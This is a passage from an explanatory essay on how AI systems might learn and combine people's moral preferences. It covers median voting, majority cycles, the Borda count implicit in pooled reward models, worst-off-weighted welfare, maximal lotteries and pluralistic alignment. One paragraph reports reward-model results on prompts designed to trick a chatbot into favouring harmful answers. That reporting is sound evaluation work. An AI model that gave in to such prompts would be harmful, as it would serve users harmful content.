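The argument against this is that people can call something right without giving anything up. A person who says that cheats deserve punishment but never makes a sacrifice to punish them may lack willpower, or may not really believe it. Choices that require a sacrifice provide some evidence about which explanation is correct. P also depends on wording, as the trade-off game shows, so a system that learned it would have to decide whose wording to use.

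P also sets no limit on how much money a person should give up to do what is right. Take a dictator who thinks splitting $10 is very right and keeping it very wrong, but whose μ is only 1. Keeping the money has a utility of 9 and splitting it has a utility of 6. A system that acted on P alone would give away $5 of this person's money against their wishes, and it would also give away $5,000.

Wojtowicz and colleagues showed participants what a model had inferred about them from each choice and let them keep or remove each statement. For moral dilemmas, these corrections improved predictions of other choices by 4.5 percentage points. For films, the corrections did not improve predictions, but people still preferred the description of their tastes that included them. Approval of a description is therefore weak evidence that it is accurate, though a correction could also express a value that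 the person fails to act on.

What a system should learn depends largely on who makes the sacrifice. A system that helps a hospital write rules for allocating kidneys has good reason to learn what people think is right and leave out their self-interest. A system that spends a user's own money also needs v and μ, because how much to sacrifice is the user's decision. Since choices alone can't separate μ from P, such a system would have to ask Ruth what she thinks is right, in more than one wording, and check with her before acting on any answer she has never been willing to spend money on.

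## Combining the values of many people

A system that spends Ruth's own money can ask her what to do with it, but one that runs a shared fund or writes rules for a hospital has to combine many people's differing preferences into one ranking or decision, which is called aggregation. There may be an obvious compromise if people differ in only one way, but if they differ in two, a majority may prefer some alternative to any decision the system makes.

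### Five people and one decision

Suppose an AI system pays money out of a fund owned by five people, who must decide how much of every $10 it should give to strangers. Their favourite amounts are $0, $2, $3, $5 and $9. Their preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each person likes an amount less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that the median favourite, here $3, then beats every other amount in a majority vote. The three people who want $3 or less vote for it over any higher amount, and the three who want $3 or more vote for it over any lower amount.

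The median also gives nobody a reason to lie. If the system used the average, $3.80, the person who wants $5 could claim to want $10 and raise it to $4.80. With the median, that claim would change nothing, and naming an amount below $3 would only push the result further from $5. Raters of AI answers have the same incentive to exaggerate when their ratings are averaged, as Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. If two people rate an answer 6 and a third thinks it deserves a 3, the third can lower the average from 5 to 4 by reporting 0, but can't move the median.

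Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, proved that hardly any other rules have this property. He considered rules in which people report only their favourite, everyone counts equally, and no other result would make someone better off without making anyone else worse off. If lying never benefits anyone under such a rule, the rule must take the median of people's reports and some fixed ballots, fewer than the number of people, that the designer adds in advance. With five people, four fixed ballots of $5 would make $5 the default, and the result would move only if all five wanted less or all five wanted more.

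The median doesn't depend on how far from it the other people's preferred amounts are. If the person who wants $9 wanted only $4, the median would still be $3.

### Three people and a circle

Suppose the system must also decide how severely to treat people who cheat the fund. Generosity and severity each run from 0 to 10, and there are three policies: Frugal (2 for generosity, 2 for severity), Generous (8 and 2) and Strict (5 and 7.2). On a graph, the policies form an equilateral triangle. Three people each have an ideal near a different corner, leaning towards the next corner round, and between any two policies they prefer the one closer to their ideal.

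| Person | Ideal generosity | Ideal severity | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 3.0 | 2.0 | Frugal, Generous, Strict |
| Ben | 7.5 | 2.9 | Generous, Strict, Frugal |
| Carla | 4.5 | 6.3 | Strict, Frugal, Generous |

Anna and Carla prefer Frugal to Generous, Anna and Ben prefer Generous to Strict, and Ben and Carla prefer Strict to Frugal. The majority preferences therefore form a cycle, although each person's own ranking is consistent. Whoever sets the order of voting can choose the winner, because the policy that enters last always wins. If Frugal and Generous compete first, Frugal wins and then loses to Strict.

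This can't happen when preferences are single-peaked on a line, because one of any three policies lies between the other two and nobody ranks it last, whereas here every policy is somebody's last choice.

Charles Plott worked out in 1967 when a policy that varies along two or more dimensions can survive every majority vote. If an odd number of people all have different ideals, the policy must be one person's ideal, and the others must form pairs who want to move it in exactly opposite directions. Even a small change in one person's ideal can break this balance. *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions* (McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar, 1980) extended the result to a continuous distribution of people. For any cone of directions, as many people must want to move the policy in a direction within the cone as want to move it in a direction within the opposite cone.

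Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that when no policy survives and people prefer whatever is closer to their ideal, a series of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, showed that much the same holds for almost any continuous preferences, and that the votes can even end at a policy that everyone likes less than some alternative. Three votes are enough to do this to Anna, Ben and Carla:

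| Policy (generosity, severity) | Distance from Anna's ideal | Distance from Ben's | Distance from Carla's | Who votes for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start: 5.0, 4.0 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 2.4 | |
| 5.5, 1.2 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 5.2 | Anna and Ben |
| 0.8, 3.0 | 2.4 | 6.7 | 5.0 | Anna and Carla |
| 8.2, 9.4 | 9.0 | 6.5 | 4.8 | Ben and Carla |

Each vote makes two people slightly better off and the third much worse off. By the end, all three are at least twice as far from their ideals as they were at the start.

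Scholars disagree about how much this matters in practice. Fiorina and Shepsle (1980), in *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics*, argue that the lack of a stable majority choice is less damaging than many political scientists feared, partly because even choices that are stable in theory depend on rules that losers will try to change. If a large population's ideals are spread almost symmetrically around a centre, a policy at the centre can lose only to others close to it, and only narrowly. Also, no developer would let a system go through an endless series of votes. But the theorems mean that it may be impossible to follow the instruction "do what the majority wants".

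### Voting on one issue at a time

The circle disappears if people vote on generosity and severity separately. The median generosity is 4.5 and the median severity is 2.9, so the system would adopt that combination. This works if each person's preferences on each issue are single-peaked and don't depend on the decision about the other. Anna's preference on severity would depend on generosity if, for example, she wanted severe penalties only when the fund was generous enough to attract cheats.

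Ben and Carla would both prefer a generosity of 5.5 and a severity of 4, so a majority could overturn the result if the rules allowed votes on packages. The result is stable because the rules forbid such votes. In *Structure-induced equilibrium and legislative choice*, Shepsle and Weingast (1981) argue that real legislatures are stable because their procedures similarly limit which alternatives can compete.

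The result also depends on how the issues are defined. Suppose people voted instead on how active the system should be overall (generosity plus severity) and on how far it should favour generosity over severity (generosity minus severity). The medians would be 10.4 and 1, which give a generosity of 5.7 and a severity of 4.7, even though nobody's preferences have changed. This is a practical form of the rotation problem in factor analysis. Two sets of factors can describe the same data equally well, but voting separately on the factors in each set can produce different policies.

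### One factor is not one line of policies

Even if a single trait explained all unselfish behaviour, majority preferences could still run in circles, and the median might not settle everything. Single-peakedness would rule out such circles, but it concerns how each person ranks the options, and a factor describes only how people differ from one another.

Suppose three people differ only in how cooperative they are, and the fund can make small, medium or large gifts. The least cooperative person prefers small gifts, then medium, then large. The next prefers medium, then large, then small. The most cooperative prefers large gifts but thinks medium ones waste money without changing anyone's life, so ranks small second and medium last. A majority then prefers small to medium, medium to large, and large to small. Majority preferences can therefore form a cycle even when people differ in only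 one trait and the policies can be ordered from small to large.

A factor also leaves much of people's behaviour unexplained, so two equally cooperative people could easily rank policies differently.

The median does work under a stronger assumption. In the choice model used for Ruth and Karl, a person's utility is a weighted sum of an option's features. If everyone's weights really lie along one line, the difference in utility between two policies is a constant plus another constant times a person's position, t, so it changes sign at most once as t rises. Some point on the line then separates everyone who prefers the first policy from everyone who prefers the second. With an odd number of people, the majority always agrees with the person whose t is the median. Economists call such preferences single-crossing. Saporiti (2007) proved in *Strategic voting on single-crossing domains* that the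 median and some related rules give people no reason to lie in this case either. The preferences in the gifts example are not single-crossing, because the least and most cooperative people both prefer small gifts to medium ones while the person between them does not.

Even people whose moral dispositions vary in many ways can have single-peaked preferences about one narrow question, such as how much the fund should give. Researchers can't tell from correlations between games whether a median exists, so they need to ask people to rank the policies directly.

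### What happens when developers pool everyone's choices

Most developers fit one reward model to choices from many people, usually without giving it information about who made each choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this amounts to using a voting rule called the Borda count. An option's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to another option, averaged over all the other options.

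The proof assumes plenty of data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a model that can give each option any score. At the best fit, each option's average predicted share of wins matches its actual share. Since a higher score always means a higher predicted share, the scores rank the options in the same order as their Borda counts. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the underlying equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on tournament results.

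Suppose three lenient people and two stricter ones consider what a system should do about a minor cheat. The table shows how much each group likes each response and how the responses score.

| Response | Utility for each of three lenient people | Utility for each of two stricter people | Borda count | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 4 | 60% | 7.6 |
| Warning | 3 | 6 | 70% | 4.2 |
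| Fine | 0 | 5 | 20% | 2.0 |

A majority prefers doing nothing to either alternative. Doing nothing also has the highest average utility and, since these preferences are single-peaked, is the median favourite. But a warning has the highest Borda count, because 40% of people prefer it to doing nothing and everyone prefers it to a fine. A reward model fitted to these choices would predict that about 58% of people prefer a warning to doing nothing, when only 40% do.

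Doing nothing would have won if nobody had mentioned a fine, so including the fine changes the result even though everyone prefers a warning to it. The lenient people could also make doing nothing win by falsely claiming to prefer a fine to a warning. The counts would then be 60% for doing nothing, 50% for a fine and 40% for a warning.

Adding near-copies of an option can also change the winner. If the options also included three paraphrases of "do nothing", and people were equally split between the four versions, each version would have a Borda count of 54% and the warning would have 52%. Halpern and colleagues consider this a particular risk for language models, which can express one answer in many ways. They describe a method by Procaccia and colleagues that gives less weight to answers that are close to many others. Its results still depend on how the designer measures closeness.

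Real reward models can also fail because they score every answer with the same parameters, so a change that improves one prediction can worsen another. Halpern and colleagues explain that such a model can score one answer below another even if everyone prefers the first.

The Borda count has the merit of favouring options that most people find acceptable over options that divide them, and a warning may well be a sensible compromise here. The problem is that developers can adopt this rule without deliberately choosing it. Many adopt a different rule by recording only the majority's choice for each pair of options before training. According to Halpern and colleagues, this ranks options by how many majority contests they win, so in the example the system would do nothing.

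Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the model predict a range of scores for each answer, so that developers can see where people disagree. They tested this on a dataset in which some raters had judged how helpful answers were and others how harmless. In one version of the method, the model's scores accounted for 89% of the variation in the helpfulness data and 77% in the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were mixed. Judging answers by the bottom of their predicted range also made the model less likely to rank harmful answers higher. Given prompts designed to trick a chatbot, this version ranked the harmful answer higher 20% of the time and another version 13%, compared with 25% for an ordinary reward model. However, a wide range doesn't show whether people disagree about generosity, severity or something else.

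### Averaging and protecting the worst-off

A natural alternative is to choose whatever gives people the highest average utility. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are from richer families and would rather not read about a grant for poorer students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility from reading about it and 20% gain 10. Average utility rises by 1.2, so the chatbot should mention the grant. But a record of users' choices would show only that 80% preferred an answer without it.

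Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover average utilities from such comparisons. Asking people to rate the strength of their preferences helps, but then someone who claims to care a thousand times more than others could dictate the result. Developers could prevent this by rescaling everyone's ratings to run from 0 to 1. But with only two options, that turns averaging back into a majority vote, and the poorer students are outvoted again.

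Averaging can also be harsh on minorities. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, describe a family of formulas that can give extra weight to people who do badly:

W = (average of u^(1−α))^(1/(1−α)).

Here u is each person's utility, and α sets how much inequality matters. W is the ordinary average when α is 0 and the geometric mean when α is 1, and it approaches the utility of the worst-off person as α grows. Suppose one policy gives four people a utility of 9 each and a fifth person 1, while another gives all five people 4. The second policy scores 4 whatever α is. The first scores 7.4 when α is 0 and 5.8 when α is 1, but only 3.5 when α is 2.

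Somebody has to choose α, because the formula doesn't determine which value is right. A high α also lets one very dissatisfied person block a policy that everyone else wants. This is a particular problem for punishment, since the worst-off person will often be the cheat. If the system counts cheats' utilities like anyone else's, a rule that protects the worst-off may forbid almost any penalty.

One comparison per person also can't show whether a population is divided. If half of all people choose a warning over doing nothing, everyone may be indifferent, or there may be two groups who feel strongly in opposite directions. A rule that protects minorities must treat these cases differently. Halpern and colleagues report that, under fairly mild assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out which types of people the population contains. Studies of moral dispositions also need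 more than one answer from each person, for example to learn whether generous people also punish.

### Choosing a voting rule openly

Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should choose the rule deliberately, using social choice theory, the study of how groups can combine individual preferences. In one proposal, a panel ranks several answers to each prompt, a stated voting rule combines the rankings, and the reward model learns from the combined ranking. In another, developers train a model to predict each individual's ratings, apply it to a simulated sample that represents the whole population, and combine the predictions.

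No rule for combining people's rankings is free of objections. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that if there are at least three options and people may rank them in any way, only a dictatorship can satisfy three modest conditions: it produces a consistent ranking, respects unanimous preferences, and ranks any two options based only on how people rank those two. Most rules, including the Borda count, violate the last condition. The choice of rule can determine the winner. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options in which three well-known rules produce three different winners.

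The accuracy of a simulated population also depends on how well each individual is modelled, and personal weights have so far added little or nothing to predictions of real choices between chatbot answers. If a model predicts nearly the same preferences for everyone, a vote among its simulated people will not reflect the disagreements it was meant to settle.

Another approach keeps the disagreement and chooses at random. A maximal lottery assigns probabilities to the options so that no other option, or mixture of options, would beat it in a majority vote on average. For Anna, Ben and Carla, each of the three policies gets a probability of one third. If one option beats all the others, the lottery always selects it, so in the minor cheat example the system would do nothing. "Nash learning from human feedback" trains language models towards this kind of solution without giving each answer a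 single score.

Halpern and colleagues describe a result by Gölz and colleagues that favours maximal lotteries. Suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1, and η measures how reliably people choose the option they like more. When η is large, the best possible average utility can be at least η times what standard training achieves. It is at most about η/2 times what a maximal lottery achieves, and no rule that uses one comparison per person can guarantee better. The guarantee weakens as people choose more reliably, because the choices of someone who always picks their favourite don't show how strongly they prefer it.

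A guarantee about average utility doesn't make the lottery fair in each case. Two people who cheat in the same way could receive different penalties by chance. Random choice seems easier to defend for a chatbot's answers to creative requests than for punishments.

### Giving several answers

Sorensen and colleagues suggest that a system need not always reduce people's values to one answer, and they distinguish three kinds of pluralism. An "Overton" model presents every reasonable view of a question, a "steerable" model adopts whichever perspective the user specifies, and a "distributional" model gives each answer as often as people in some population do.

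Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that all three have drawbacks. Someone must decide which views are reasonable, and a poor decision can make a fringe view look as well supported as a common one. Steering a model towards a group's perspective can reduce the group to a stereotype. A model that copies a population will repeat that population's harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity.

Sorensen and colleagues also found that ordinary alignment training usually moved models away from distributional pluralism. They compared models' answers to opinion surveys with the answers of people in the United States, Japan and Germany, using a measure on which 0 means identical distributions. On the American data, one version of Google's Gemma scored 0.36 before alignment training and 0.52 after. These models are now old, but the finding makes sense, since training a model to produce the highest-scoring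 answer does little to preserve the others.

More recent work tries to preserve differences among people's views. Halpern and colleagues describe a 2025 method that fits a small set of reward models whose combined choices match the share of people who prefer each answer. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to include several views in its answers, whereas an earlier system needed separate models for different communities and another to combine those models' outputs.

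Checking whether a model has really adopted a perspective is harder. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compared models' decision processes with those of the organisations they were meant to represent. In one domain, models predicted an organisation's decisions about equally well, even though some followed its decision process much more closely than others. Such models could make different decisions if the situation changed, just as a spiteful person and a fair-minded one might both punish a cheat but act differently in other situations.

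Pluralism works best when people don't all have to accept the same decision. A chatbot can explain three views about punishing cheats, and Ruth and Karl can each have an assistant that respects their own values. But a shared fund needs a single decision about whether to fine somebody. Conitzer and colleagues compare the problem to choosing a restaurant as a group, where people who disagree strongly can split up. They warn that separate AI systems may still have to deal with one another, and could come into conflict if their goals differ.

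### Should cooperative people have more votes?

All the voting rules above treat people equally. Conitzer and colleagues note that developers might reasonably depart from this, for example by giving more weight to experienced raters. Someone might also argue that a system meant to behave well should give more weight to the views of people who behave well. If there were one general cooperative trait, people's scores on it could serve as the weights.

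Suppose the original five people vote on how much the fund should give, and each vote is weighted by the amount that person wants to give. The average then rises from $3.80 to $6.26, and the median from $3 to $5. The increase comes from counting generous people's preference for generosity twice, so it isn't evidence that $5 is a better answer. If the weights came from games or questionnaires instead, people who wanted more influence could act more generously while researchers were watching.

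A cooperation score would also be a poor guide to who behaves well in general, since behaviour in games only weakly predicts helpfulness elsewhere, and the score would barely predict willingness to punish. If more cooperative people are slightly less inclined to punish, as in New Zealand, giving them extra votes might make a system a little more lenient, but only because the researchers had measured cooperation rather than another virtue.

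A broader score would need a way to weigh one virtue against another. Sun and Schwitzgebel ask whether Tara, who is stingy but fair, is a better person than Nicholle, who is generous but plays favourites. They doubt that there is a common "moral currency" for comparing them. In another example, Abigail is more compassionate and fair than Chien-Ho, but less pure and less respectful of authority. Someone who cares only about compassion and fairness will rate Abigail higher, while someone who gives all four qualities equal weight may rate Chien-Ho higher. Anyone who uses virtue to decide whose values count must therefore first make a value judgement about how much each virtue matters.

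Sun and Schwitzgebel think that rough moral comparisons between people are often reasonable and that extreme cases are easy. For example, Stalin was clearly worse than Martin Luther King Jr. Such comparisons might justify ignoring a rater who wants the system to help with murder, but they can't support giving one ordinary person 1.3 votes and another 0.8.

On Capraro and Perc's account, Karl may care about doing right as much as Ruth does, so giving him fewer votes would penalise him for his opinion, not for a lack of concern for morality. Expertise is a better reason for unequal weights when a question has a factual answer, such as whether fines reduce cheating. Being generous doesn't make anyone better at predicting that, but developers can check whose past predictions were accurate and give those people more weight.

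It is still reasonable to worry that selfish voters may support a policy only because it benefits them. Developers can address this, while giving everyone an equal vote, by asking questions where voters have nothing to gain from any answer. For example, they can ask how a system should divide money among strangers, or how it should treat someone who cheated a fund that the voters don't own.
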